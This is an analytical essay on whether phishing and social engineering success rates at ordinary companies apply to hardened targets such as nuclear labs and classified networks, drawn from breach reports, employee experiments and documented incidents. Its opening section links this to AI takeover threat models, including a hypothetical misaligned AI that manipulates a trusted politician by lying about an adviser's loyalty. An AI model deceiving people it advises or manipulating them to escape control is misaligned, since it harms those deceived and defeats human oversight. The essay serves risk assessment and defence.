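# Do Social Engineering Rates at Ordinary Companies Hold for the Most Hardened Targets?

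## What a base rate is and what makes a target hardened

Social engineering means getting a person to give access, information or help by deceiving, persuading or pressuring them. The person may be a help-desk clerk who resets a password for a caller posing as a colleague, or an accountant who opens an attachment that looks like an invoice. Ross Anderson wrote in *Psychology and Usability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, that deception had become the main way of defeating online security. Many people go much further and conclude that because attackers usually get into companies through people, they can get into anything that way, including classified networks (government networks for secret information, kept apart from the public internet), intelligence agencies, and nuclear command systems (the people, procedures and communications that decide on, authorise and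 transmit nuclear orders).

Kevin Mitnick stated the inference most plainly at a US Senate hearing in March 2000, six weeks after he left prison. The US broadcaster PBS published excerpts as *the testimony of an ex-hacker*, and the full record is the US Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack: Is the Government Safe?* (2000). Mitnick told the senators that he had broken into every system he ever targeted except one, and that he had talked employees of the tax and social security agencies into running commands for him. When the chairman asked whether all systems, government and private, were vulnerable, he answered "Absolutely." Later that year, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) wrote in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* the line that security textbooks still quote: "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." IEEE's topic page *Social Engineering (security)*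 makes the more measured claim that even technically hardened systems were vulnerable when attackers could deceive the people authorised to use them.

Mitnick's evidence was narrower than his answer. He named telephone companies, electronics and computer makers, a newspaper and two civilian agencies whose staff he could reach by phone, but no classified network, intelligence agency or nuclear command system. He also thought other hackers mostly worked differently, through flaws in software.

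The inference matters for AI because, if it holds, technical defences do little against an AI that can persuade the people behind them. In the book chapter that *Superintelligence 8* summarises for a reading group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over the world, partly by helping it escape human control. In 2025, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that defensive technology could stop the AI takeover described in the scenario *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, challenged him in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* to write out how the AIs would fail once corporate and political leaders already trusted them.

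A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), illustrates that trust with a politician who relies on an AI that has been right many times. When the AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal, the politician has no special reason to doubt this claim more than the others. The post predicts that such an AI would move most people to do something "slightly crazy", but not that it would convince them that 1+1=3. Company breach figures mostly concern strangers and impostors, so they don't measure how well a trusted adviser can persuade someone who already holds authority.

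### Deceived employees, recruits and volunteers

Official definitions of social engineering differ in breadth. The definitions in NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, are all based on tricking or deceiving someone. SNIA's *social engineering*, from the storage industry's association, reproduces an international standard's definition with the wider phrase "manipulating people". In a prepared statement, Mitnick also described himself as "tricking or persuading" people. The wider sense is the useful one here because an intelligence officer who pays a clerk for documents may not have lied to the clerk.

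An insider is a person with authorised access who harms the organisation, knowingly or not. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) sorts insiders by several characteristics. The two that matter most for base rates are whether the person acts deliberately and whether somebody outside directs them. A deceived employee does harm unwittingly, at an outsider's prompting. A recruit acts deliberately because somebody brought them in with money, argument, flattery or threats. A volunteer also acts deliberately, but offers their services without being approached.

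Only the deceived employee and the recruit result from the attacker's efforts. Intelligence services treat recruitment as a skill. Randy Burkett, in *Rethinking an Old Approach*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, urged recruiters to learn from research since the early 1980s on what motivates people and how to influence them. A volunteer shows that the organisation employed someone willing to betray it, but counting volunteers doesn't show how often an outsider could produce such a person on demand, inside a particular system, by a particular date. The distinction isn't always clear, since a recruiter may find someone with a grievance who was already close to volunteering. Even so, a list of famous spies that includes both recruits and volunteers will overstate what persuasion can do.

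### Three rates

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group over a defined time or number of attempts. For social engineering, there are three natural ways to define the group, and they give very different rates for the same events.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 staff, all with some access, and every organisation in its sector has a similar year. Over that year, attackers send each staff member 20 deceptive messages, which makes 20,000 approaches. Ten succeed, each with a different person. The last column of the table shows a luckier version, in which only one message succeeds in each organisation.

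| Rate | What it measures | Ten successes | One success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-approach | Share of attempts on individual people that succeed | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Per-person | Share of people with access who are compromised in a year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Per-organisation | Share of organisations with at least one compromise in the year | 100% | 100% |

With ten successes, the per-organisation rate is 2,000 times the per-approach rate. It also stays at 100% when the number of victims falls by nine tenths, because it measures only whether anyone at all gave way. Nearly every company can therefore have suffered a breach even if staff almost never fall for anything. Mitnick's boast of breaking into all systems but one resembles a per-organisation rate, because it counts systems and leaves out any clerk who hung up on him.

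The risk also depends on how many people have access to what the attacker wants. Suppose only five of the 1,000 do. At the same per-person rate of 1% a year, one of those five would give way about once in twenty years. But a competent attacker would target those five. At 0.05% per approach, the attacker would need about 2,000 messages to expect one success. That is 400 to each person, or more than one a day for a year, and somebody would probably notice. A skilled attacker might do far better with a few well-prepared approaches, but we can't tell how much better from the mass-mailing figure.

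The count of successes is uncertain because capable insiders hide. Martin and Mercer argue that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they assume that if they have found no evidence of it, there is none. Any rate based on discovered cases is therefore a lower bound. This is a particular problem for secret organisations, which have reasons not to publish what they find.

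### The four protections

A hardened target is an organisation or system protected by isolation, vetting, divided authority and close monitoring together. Plenty of companies have one or two of these protections, but even a well-run bank does not have all four.

Isolation removes the path between an outsider and the system. Its strict form is an air gap, in which the protected system has no network connection to outside systems. The purpose is to make whatever a deceived person gives away useless at a distance. A stolen password, for example, is of little use if it can't be entered over the internet. In his prepared statement, Mitnick ranked computers from least to most vulnerable as stand-alone, on a local network, on a local network with dial-up access, and connected to the internet. He didn't think isolation was complete protection. Someone can unknowingly install hostile software on a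 stand-alone machine, and an intruder who can't reach the machine may be able to walk into the off-site storage facility and ask for its backups.

Vetting screens people before they get access, to keep out those who mean harm or whom an outsider could easily buy or blackmail. It does much less to stop an honest employee from being deceived. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer distinguish such "pre-trust" measures from the "in-trust" measures that follow once a person has access. In-trust measures are important because most known insiders turned after joining. Nuclear forces, for example, have a personnel reliability program that continually screens people who work with nuclear weapons or their command systems. The effectiveness of all these measures is less certain than their prestige suggests. Martin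 and Mercer, who are sympathetic to the field, concede that many of its practices have little empirical basis and that practitioners still struggle to find valid early signs of an insider.

Divided authority prevents any one person, whether deceived or disloyal, from completing a critical step alone. The best-known form is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together. The rule works best if the two people judge independently, and the psychological evidence on this is mixed. Anderson describes Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which only 29% of subjects held out against a group that gave plainly wrong answers about the length of lines. He also describes John Darley and Bibb Latané's finding that a lone bystander helped a person in apparent distress 85% of the time, compared with 31% for someone who thought four others were watching. Later studies of camera footage,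 however, found that bystanders stepped in to calm nine out of ten public conflicts. None of these people had a written duty to check a partner, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to a pair of trained officers.

Monitoring means watching what people and machines do after they have access, to catch an intruder or insider before the damage is done and to deter those who expect to be caught. It helps only where it covers the route the attacker takes. Mitnick described taking over the telephone switch that served a target's modem and collecting passwords there, where nobody auditing the target computer would have seen it.

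### A foothold and the effect an attacker wants

A foothold is an attacker's first working access, before reaching what the attacker wants. Mitnick's account of getting into Motorola, the electronics company, shows how many steps can separate the two. First he persuaded operations staff to read him the code from their security device. The code changed every 60 seconds, so he had to ring again each time he connected. Then he persuaded employees to open an account for him on one of their machines. Finally he got an engineer's password, despite the engineer's "vigorous reluctance", by posing as a colleague and pretending to have a form in front of him on which the engineer had written it down. From the engineer's machine he could connect to the one he wanted.

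Each step needed only one person to agree, and the attacker could use whatever that person granted over a telephone line. If the target machine had been air-gapped, the code and both accounts would not have let him reach it. If opening an account had required two people, he would have had to fool both. Monitoring might have caught the repeated calls asking for the code. Vetting would probably not have helped, since nobody at Motorola was disloyal.

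The distance also depends on what the attacker wants. Mitnick told the senators that another time he called Motorola as he left work, and by the time he had walked home 15 to 20 minutes later, he had gotten the source code for one of its phones copied to a server. One obliging person can be enough to steal a copy, but it generally takes more to make a guarded system act and keep acting while its owners try to stop it. Successful thefts of secrets should therefore be counted separately from successful seizures of control.

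### Whether company rates carry over

The argument that rates from ordinary companies carry over to hardened organisations starts from the fact that hardened organisations also employ human beings. Martin and Mercer hold that everyone is susceptible to social engineering to some extent. Anderson's chapter shows how far people will go in obeying a voice of authority. Between 1995 and 2005, a telephone hoaxer calling himself "Officer Scott" ordered managers at more than 68 American stores and restaurants to detain and strip-search young employees, and a number of them did. Stanley Milgram's experiments found that over 60% of subjects would do immoral things when told to, though Anderson notes that the work is now controversial. The hoax gives no success rate per approach without a count of the managers who refused.

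Anderson also argues that manipulating people becomes more attractive as designers close off the easier technical attacks. If he is right, a hardened target should expect more frequent and more skilled social engineering than a shop does. Written rules may not help much. Mitnick pointed out that the companies he entered had had policies and procedures for years, and that he got in because employees were willing to bypass them.

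One can accept nearly all of this and still argue against transfer, because of the systems around the person. Martin and Mercer call insider risk a systems problem that needs systems solutions. A store manager fooled by Officer Scott could do what he asked at once, alone, with nobody checking. An officer in a nuclear command system may be just as easy to fool about a parcel delivery, and that sort of lie may well succeed at a similar rate per approach in both places. But the officer can't give a caller power over the command system by telephone, because the officer doesn't hold that power alone and the caller can't reach the system.

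## Ordinary companies: how often people let attackers in

The figures usually quoted on how attackers get into companies come from annual reports on known breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries and found a "human element" in 62% of them. Of the breaches not caused by employees' mistakes or misuse, 31% began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. Exploits also ranked first in *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, at 32% of intrusions. Voice phishing, in which the attacker deceives someone by phone, came next at 11%. Email phishing, which uses a fraudulent message to get someone to click a link, open a file or type in a password, made up 6%.

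The 62% covers much more than social engineering. Verizon puts phishing at 16% of breaches and pretexting, in which the attacker invents a situation to win someone's trust, at 6%. Together they make up at most about a third of the 62%. The rest must involve people in other ways, presumably including mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong address.

### Shares of known breaches

Verizon gathers anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, forensics specialists, police forces and insurers. Its 2026 report covers October 2024 to November 2025. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. A case therefore enters the sample if the victim noticed it and a contributor learned of it and passed it on. Verizon warns that disclosure laws and the places where its contributors do business affect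 what it can see. Mandiant's sample is narrower, consisting of the targeted attacks that its own consultants investigated during 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work.

Neither sample includes companies that had no breach, so neither can show how likely a company is to be breached. Suppose ten of 1,000 companies are breached in a year, six of them through a deceived employee. A report on those breaches would attribute 60% of them to social engineering, but a company's chance of being breached that way would be 0.6%.

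Phishing's share of breaches can also change when employees are just as easy to fool as before. If companies had fixed every software flaw and nothing else had changed, phishing's share of the remaining breaches in Verizon's data would have risen from 16% to about 23%. Likewise, the fall in Mandiant's share for email phishing, from 14% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, doesn't show that staff became warier. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a Mandiant vice-president (Kutscher, 2026), links the fall to better automated filters and to attackers moving to the telephone.

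Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Many attackers used AI for help, and Verizon found that the median one had used it for 15 documented techniques. But the figures mostly reflect what human attackers achieved.

### A survey that includes companies with no breach

Calculating a rate per organisation requires a random sample that includes companies where nothing happened. The British government commissions a survey with such a sample every year. Interviewers questioned 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025 for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office. The rates, weighted to represent British businesses as a whole, vary widely depending on what one counts.

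| Experienced in the past 12 months | All businesses | Large businesses (250+ staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, including failed attempts | 43% | 69% |
| A phishing attack | 38% | 63% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 48% |
| A cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 6% |
| An outsider getting into files or networks | 1% | 3% |

The survey's headline figure, 43% of businesses, includes firms that only spotted one fraudulent email and deleted it. The 19% figure is stricter, but it still includes some failed attacks, because a phishing email counts as a crime if an employee engaged with it, for example by opening the attachment, or if the sender aimed it at that particular firm or person. So the share of businesses that knew an employee had given something away is probably well below 19%. Only about a fifth of the businesses with a breach or attack, or about 8% of all businesses, suffered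 any bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files.

The bottom row is closest to what people imagine when they hear that hackers "got in", but it covers every method of entry, not only deception. The survey included just 155 large businesses, and 3% of those is about five firms, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. The figure also includes only the intrusions that firms noticed, and many would struggle to notice them, since only 30% of businesses monitored their users. Only 47% used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, so these companies are far from hardened. The survey doesn't cover government networks, because it leaves out the public sector apart from schools, colleges and universities.

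### Experiments on employees

Figures for how often a single approach succeeds come from employers who send their own staff fake phishing emails and record who falls for them. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, analysed one of the largest such experiments. They worked with a company that had more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees, at random times over 15 months, from July 2019 to October 2020. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but not that they were in a study. The emails imitated ordinary mass phishing, such as a prompt to check a password or a parcel notice with an attachment.

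The company recorded clicks and "dangerous actions", meaning submitting a password to the fake website or allowing an attached document to run its macros (small programs inside the file). Employees clicked on 5.67% of the 117,864 emails and took a dangerous action on 4.14%. Over the whole period, 32% of employees clicked at least once and 25% took at least one dangerous action.

The 4.14% is an average over all employees, about two thirds of whom saw a warning above each fake email that it looked suspicious. Given that split, the rate works out to about 7.6% without a warning and 2.4% with one. A real phishing email that gets past the filters without being flagged is more like the case with no warning.

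Later studies found similar or higher rates. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital organisation, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake phishing emails that a research university sent its staff between 2016 and 2020.

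| Study | Employees | Rate per email | Fell at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 5.7% clicked, 4.1% took a dangerous action | 32% clicked, 25% took a dangerous action (8 emails) |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | About 13% clicked | 56% clicked (about 8 emails) |
| Tóth and colleagues | Over 1,300 | 5.1% took an unsafe action | 35.5% took an unsafe action (up to 10 emails) |
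| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 | 12.5% clicked, 3.0% submitted a password where measured | Not given |

These averages combine lures with very different success rates. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, and 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. In the European study, a fake notice that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a project-tracking tool, succeeded 36% of the time, though only two of the 30 groups received it. Nobody fell for two of the study's other emails. A competent attacker would choose lures like the vacation policy message, so averages over good and bad lures probably understate how often such an attacker would succeed.

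The experiments also provide little evidence about the most carefully prepared approaches. Lain and colleagues deliberately tested broad campaigns rather than messages written for one person. The company had also planned an email whose sender posed as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused too much confusion. Other channels may work better than email. Across 35 simulated campaigns by voice, text message and similar means, Verizon found a median success rate 40% higher than by email in relative terms, so an email rate of 5% would correspond to about 7%.

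### What training changed

Lain and colleagues sent half the employees to a training page whenever they took a dangerous action. This group took 2,730 dangerous actions in all, compared with 2,155 in the group that never saw the page. One possible reason is that the page made employees too confident in the company's defences. In a questionnaire that only 151 people completed, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe.

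At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message. The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. How recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. Over half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who started one but didn't finish, but more careful people may be more likely to finish.

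Tóth and colleagues report the most encouraging result. Employees had to complete a short course after every failure before they could go back to work, and the failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the mix of emails changed during the year, so easier lures could explain some of the fall. The researchers also report that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, 69% of those who clicked did so only once, although half the participants had no training page. At failure rates this low, most people who fail once won't fail again in the next few emails, even without training.

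Some of the disagreement may come from what the training contained. Hydari and colleagues estimated that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, and that a smaller part results from the earlier click itself. Training pages that explained the message's emotional pull and urged people to report it could largely remove that smaller part, while pages that annotated the fake email slightly increased it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up to the Lain experiment, found that training worked as well when employees got it later, at a less busy moment, and that rewards did not help.

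The randomised experiments deserve more weight than the before-and-after comparison. In them, training raised or lowered the failure rate by a couple of points, while the choice of lure changed it by almost 30. Email warnings helped far more than any of the training, but they work only on messages that a filter has already flagged as suspicious.

### How often and how fast employees report

An employee who recognises a phishing email can also warn everyone else. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious messages. Staff reported about 9% of the fake emails, roughly twice the share that led to a dangerous action. Around 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated from these figures that a campaign aimed at 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, very likely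 with one in the first five minutes. Reporting didn't decline over the 15 months.

The university staff reported a smaller share of emails, 5.6%, and a small group made many of those reports. Staff who had reported one test reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, only 6% of those who took a dangerous action reported the email straight away.

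Even a report made within five minutes may come too late to save the first machine. Criminal groups now divide the work, with one group breaking in and another using the access. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over in such cases fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. A quick report can still protect the other recipients and help get the intruder out before serious damage starts. It also makes each extra message a risk for the attacker, because its recipient might be the one who reports the attack. An attacker who writes to only one person avoids that added risk but gives up the better odds of success that come from writing to many.

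### What a click gives an attacker

When someone clicks a link, the attacker learns that the address works and that the person is willing to follow instructions, but on an up-to-date computer the click usually gives the attacker no control over anything. If the attacker knows how to exploit a flaw in the browser, the web page may be able to install hostile software. Otherwise the attacker needs the person to do something more.

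Many people who click go no further. The university's staff clicked on 12.5% of emails, but in the rounds that measured password submission, they submitted one on only 3.0%. Lain and colleagues' partner company did not check whether submitted passwords were real, so some employees may have typed nonsense. Even a real password may not be enough if the login requires a second proof of identity. This is one reason attackers now telephone help desks, and Kutscher describes groups that persuade help-desk staff to get them past this check. Running a macro is more serious than submitting a password, because it runs the attacker's program on the employee's machine with the employee's access.

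Each of these successes gives the attacker at most a foothold. An ordinary company often connects its email, files and administrators' accounts to one network, so an intruder can reach many other systems from one employee's computer. An air gap around the most valuable system would block that route to it.

The experiments also bypass the email filters that real attackers have to get past. UC San Diego Health set its email system to let the fake messages through, whereas one large business told the British survey's interviewers that it blocks over 1,000 phishing attempts a week. The per-approach rates are therefore per delivered message, and the rates per message sent would be lower, perhaps by a lot.

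Even low rates leave a large firm exposed, because an attacker who will settle for any employee can try them all. If 1,000 people receive the weakest lure from the San Diego study, about 18 will click. If they receive an unflagged email like those Lain and colleagues tested, about 76 will take a dangerous action. Training that halved the rate would still leave 38. Repeated attempts also catch more people. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of staff had clicked after one month and 56% after eight, and hundreds of people who had ignored seven fake emails fell for the eighth.

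An attacker who needs one particular person faces different odds. About two thirds of the employees in the Lain and Tóth studies, and 44% in the San Diego one, never fell for anything in the series. These studies can't show whether people with sensitive jobs do better, because they compared employees by such things as age and computer use and did not single out those with the most valuable access.

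### What the figures leave out

Criminals generally don't need any particular victim. Ransomware, which locks a company's data until it pays, featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and almost any firm that can pay is a suitable target. Mandiant describes groups that gain access to many organisations by high-volume, opportunistic methods and then sell that access or pass it on. These attackers can try another company when they meet strong defences, so breach statistics contain a disproportionate number of organisations that were easy to enter. This makes it risky to apply the statistics to hardened targets, but it doesn't prove that those targets are safe. A well-defended organisation could have few breaches because its defences work or because few capable attackers have tried to get in, and an attacker who wants that organisation in particular won't switch to an easier one.

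Unreported breaches have the opposite effect. Of the British businesses that identified a breach or attack, only 40% reported the most disruptive one to anybody outside. Other businesses never learn they were breached, and in 48% of Mandiant's investigations, the victim first heard of the intrusion from an outside party or the attackers themselves. The median intrusion in Mandiant's cases lasted 14 days before discovery, but the median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so they can no longer tell how an intruder got in when they discover an intrusion that old. The published shares for each method of entry therefore reflect criminals who are easier to detect more than the patient, state-backed groups that would be most likely to attack a classified network.

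The email experiments record failed attempts precisely, but there is no comparable count of failed attempts by telephone, bribery or long-cultivated friendship. A large travel company told the British interviewers that criminals had spent 12 months researching one employee for a telephone fraud that almost cost the company half a million pounds. A list of successful attacks would omit this one because the criminals didn't get the money.

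## Phishing of nuclear laboratories, their regulator and government officials

Institutions that guard secrets seldom disclose how many phishing messages reach their staff, so the public usually hears only about the ones that succeed. For a few attacks on American nuclear institutions, officials have disclosed both how many messages arrived and how many succeeded. These cases allow a rough check on whether staff there are harder to deceive than a company's employees.

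### Two attacks on Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee does classified and unclassified research for the US Department of Energy. In December 2007 its director, Thom Mason, told staff in a letter that the lab had suffered a sophisticated cyberattack. *Phishing Attack Hits National Labs* (Vaas, 2007) reports that the attackers sent the first email on 29 October and used seven versions. One advertised a scientific conference, and another posed as notice of a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. About 1,100 of these messages entered the lab's network (*Lab visitor info may have been accessed*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2007). About 11 employees opened an attachment or clicked a link, which let the attackers install malicious software and remove data.

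The attackers may have copied an unclassified database containing the birth dates and Social Security numbers of people who visited the lab between 1990 and 2004. The lab wrote to 12,000 of them, and Munger (2008) reported in January that the lab had not heard of any misuse. Mason maintained that all the lab's security systems were in place and in compliance when the attack happened.

Other laboratories received similar emails that autumn. A spokesman for Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, said in ABC News' *Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs* (2007) that employees had received about 1,000 messages with attachments, but that the lab's security systems had stopped the attack. At Los Alamos, the other main weapons design lab, intruders got into a small number of computers on the unclassified network and took what a spokesman called "a significant amount of data". US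 officials told ABC they believed the attacks came from China. Two of the three labs known to be targets lost data, but Mason wrote that the attackers had tried numerous institutions, and those that kept them out had little reason to announce it.

Attackers targeted Oak Ridge again on 7 April 2011 with an email that seemed to come from the human resources department. *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Breached by Phishing Email, IE Exploit* (Rashid, 2011) gives the usual figures of about 530 employees who received the email and 57 who clicked on the link. The lab's spokeswoman, Barbara Penland, said in Dark Reading's *Phishing Attack Hits Oak Ridge National Laboratory* that there were more than 570 emails.

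The link led to a web page that exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer, then a common browser. The exploit worked on only two of the 57 employees' machines. The malware stayed hidden for about a week before it began sending data out, and it deleted itself from machines it couldn't infect. Administrators noticed the transmission and cleaned the machines sending the data, but then found more infected ones. On 15 April they cut off the whole lab's internet access. eWeek reported that the lab was still disconnected ten days later.

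Estimates of the data loss differ. The lab's deputy director put the loss at a few megabytes, and Penland put it at less than a gigabyte. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* gives a figure of about one gigabyte and names China as the suspected sponsor.

After the 2007 attack, Mason wrote that it was worth reminding staff about email security. More than three years later, one in nine recipients clicked. A message from one's own personnel office is probably more convincing than an invitation to an unfamiliar conference, so the click rate doesn't show that the reminders failed.

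### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US nuclear power industry, investigated 17 compromises or attempted compromises of the commission's computers between 2010 and November 2013. Nextgov's *Nuke Regulator Hacked by Suspected Foreign Powers* (2014) describes the findings, which a journalist obtained through an open-records request. In one case, someone emailed about 215 employees, asking them to verify their accounts by clicking a link and logging in. Twelve employees clicked the link, which went to a Google spreadsheet. The commission never learned what, if anything, they typed there, but it cleaned their systems and changed their user profiles. Investigators traced the spreadsheet's creator to a foreign country, which they did not name.

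In another case, intruders broke into an employee's personal email account and used its contact list to send an infected PDF to 16 colleagues. One colleague opened it, which infected that person's computer. Investigators tried to trace the intruders, but the internet provider had already destroyed its logs for that day. The inspector general also described a set of targeted emails that led to one compromise, but did not say how many people received them.

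These employees had to take annual training that covered phishing. A spokesman said the firewall and reports from staff stopped the vast majority of attempts, so the 17 incidents are a small and unrepresentative share of all attempts. The commission holds information that a foreign government might want, including records of the location and condition of reactors. Carrier Management (2014) noted that the inspector general did not say whether the intruders had stolen any data.

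### Soldiers and the voice of a colonel

The best-known phishing test on military personnel was run at West Point, the US Army's academy, in spring 2004. Aaron Ferguson, a visiting professor from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, designed it and described it in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*. He randomly chose four cadets from each of the four year groups in each of 32 companies, 512 in all. They received an email from a Colonel Robert Melville, which said there was a problem with their grade report and told them to click a link to check it. The academy's address book listed no Colonel Melville, and the email placed his office on the seventh floor of a building that had no seventh floor.

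Eighty percent of the cadets clicked. Among first-year students, 90% did, despite four hours of lessons on computer security. One cadet explained that the email had looked suspicious but came from a colonel. Ferguson had exploited a habit the academy taught, which was to do whatever a colonel asked.

Several features of the test pushed the rate up. Ferguson sent the email three weeks before the end of term, when cadets were anxious about their grades. Three days earlier, the academy's commandant had sent the final-year students a genuine email asking them to come in and check their grade reports. Ferguson doubted that this mattered much, because second- and third-year students, who had not received it, clicked about as often. He also warned against generalising from such a small trial. Dodge and Ferguson repeated the exercise in September 2004, hoping to develop a measure the academy could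 use every year.

The cadets were students, without the experience or clearances of the people who run nuclear command systems, and the result is more than twenty years old. But it is relevant to those systems in one respect, because military obedience can help an impostor who sounds like a superior. A rule that lets people refuse an improperly authenticated order therefore matters more in a military organisation than in one where staff already feel free to argue.

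In the summer of 2015, attackers sent 30,000 emails to a West Coast university, according to CBS News' *Russian hack almost brought the U.S. military to its knees*. Somebody forwarded four of them to staff of the Joint Chiefs, the most senior officers in the US military, and one recipient opened theirs. Within an hour, the attackers controlled the unclassified email system used by some 3,500 people and had the login credentials of hundreds of senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Martin Dempsey. The Pentagon had to take the network down and spent about two weeks replacing hardware and software. US officials blamed Russia.

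### The rates side by side

The table gives the per-approach rate for each case, with a 95% confidence interval. The interval is the range of underlying rates that fits the count reasonably well, allowing for chance but not for errors in the counts or differences between lures.

| Case | Approaches | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 2007 | About 1,100 messages | About 11 employees deceived | 1.0% | 0.6–1.8% |
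| Oak Ridge, 2011: clicks | About 530 recipients | 57 clicked | 10.8% | 8.4–13.7% |
| Oak Ridge, 2011: infections | About 530 recipients | 2 machines infected through the link | 0.4% | 0.1–1.4% |
| Nuclear regulator: login request | About 215 recipients | 12 clicked | 5.6% | 3.2–9.5% |
| Nuclear regulator: colleague's account | 16 recipients | 1 infected | 6.3% | 1–28% |
| Joint Staff, 2015 | 4 recipients | 1 opened the email | 25% | 5–70% |
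| West Point test, 2004 | 512 cadets | About 410 clicked | 80% | 76–83% |

The click rates for Oak Ridge in 2011 and for the regulator's login request fall within the range of averages that studies found at companies, about 6% to 13%. The two smallest cases are very weak evidence, since one person acting differently would have changed the rate completely.

The much lower 1.0% for Oak Ridge in 2007 may understate the share of people deceived, because it is the number of people deceived divided by the number of messages received, and there were seven versions of the message. If every recipient got all seven, the 1,100 messages went to only about 157 people, and 7% of them fell for at least one. If each message went to a different person, the rate was 1%. The published accounts don't establish where the rate fell between these two figures.

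These rates probably overstate how often the average phishing email works at a nuclear institution, because investigators wrote up these attacks after someone had fallen for them. Any victims the investigators missed would make the rates too low. Even so, there is no sign in these cases that working at such an institution makes people dramatically harder to fool. There is little reason to expect it would, since vetting doesn't test whether someone can spot a forged email.

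The two Oak Ridge rates from 2011 also show how much the success of a click depends on the recipient's machine. More than 10% of recipients clicked, but fewer than 1 in 25 of those clicks infected a machine. The two infected machines were still enough to give the attackers a foothold, and the malicious software was on several machines before administrators shut the network off. The attack therefore succeeded against the organisation even though almost all the individual emails failed.

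### Classified networks

None of the officials or journalists who described these attacks reported that the intruders had reached a classified network. Penland said the 2011 attack had not touched Oak Ridge's classified networks, which had no connection to the public internet. The lab's managers did not believe that the 2007 attackers had obtained classified data. The data Los Alamos lost came from its unclassified network. Officials said that no classified information had been compromised in the attack on the Joint Staff, according to The Washington Times (2015).

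This fits the view that isolation limits what a deceived employee can give away, but the evidence is thinner than the list suggests. Most of these statements came from the institutions themselves, some while investigators were still working out what had happened. Nobody has reported that the attackers tried to cross into the classified side and failed, and in 2011 they seem to have been after business systems. These incidents therefore don't show that the isolation would stop an attack, and malicious software has crossed into isolated networks elsewhere.

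The computers in these cases were connected to the internet and received outside email, much like those of a large company, so they were not hardened targets. The rates therefore describe how easily outsiders can deceive people who work for sensitive institutions. They are weak evidence of how often outsiders can get into those institutions' most protected systems. Measuring that would require a separate count of attempts against those systems.

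Unclassified data can still help an attacker. A list of everyone who visited a nuclear laboratory over 14 years would be a good starting point for choosing whom to approach next. The attacks also forced both Oak Ridge and the Joint Staff to shut down systems that thousands of people used for their daily work, which would have been a success for an attacker who wanted to cause disruption.

### The 2026 campaign against officials' Signal accounts

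A much larger recent campaign targeted officials' accounts on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, rather than office networks. In March 2026, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, warned in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* that Russian intelligence services had got into thousands of individual accounts worldwide. The targets included current and former US officials, military personnel, politicians and journalists. The attackers got in by asking people for access, not by breaking the encryption or finding a flaw in the app.

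They did this in two main ways. In one, the attacker impersonates someone the target knows and sends a link or QR code. If the target follows it, the app adds the attacker's device to the account. The attacker can then read the messages, while the target keeps using the account and may notice nothing. In the other, an account with a name like "Signal Support" warns of suspicious activity and asks for a verification code and PIN. A target who supplies them loses the account to the attacker.

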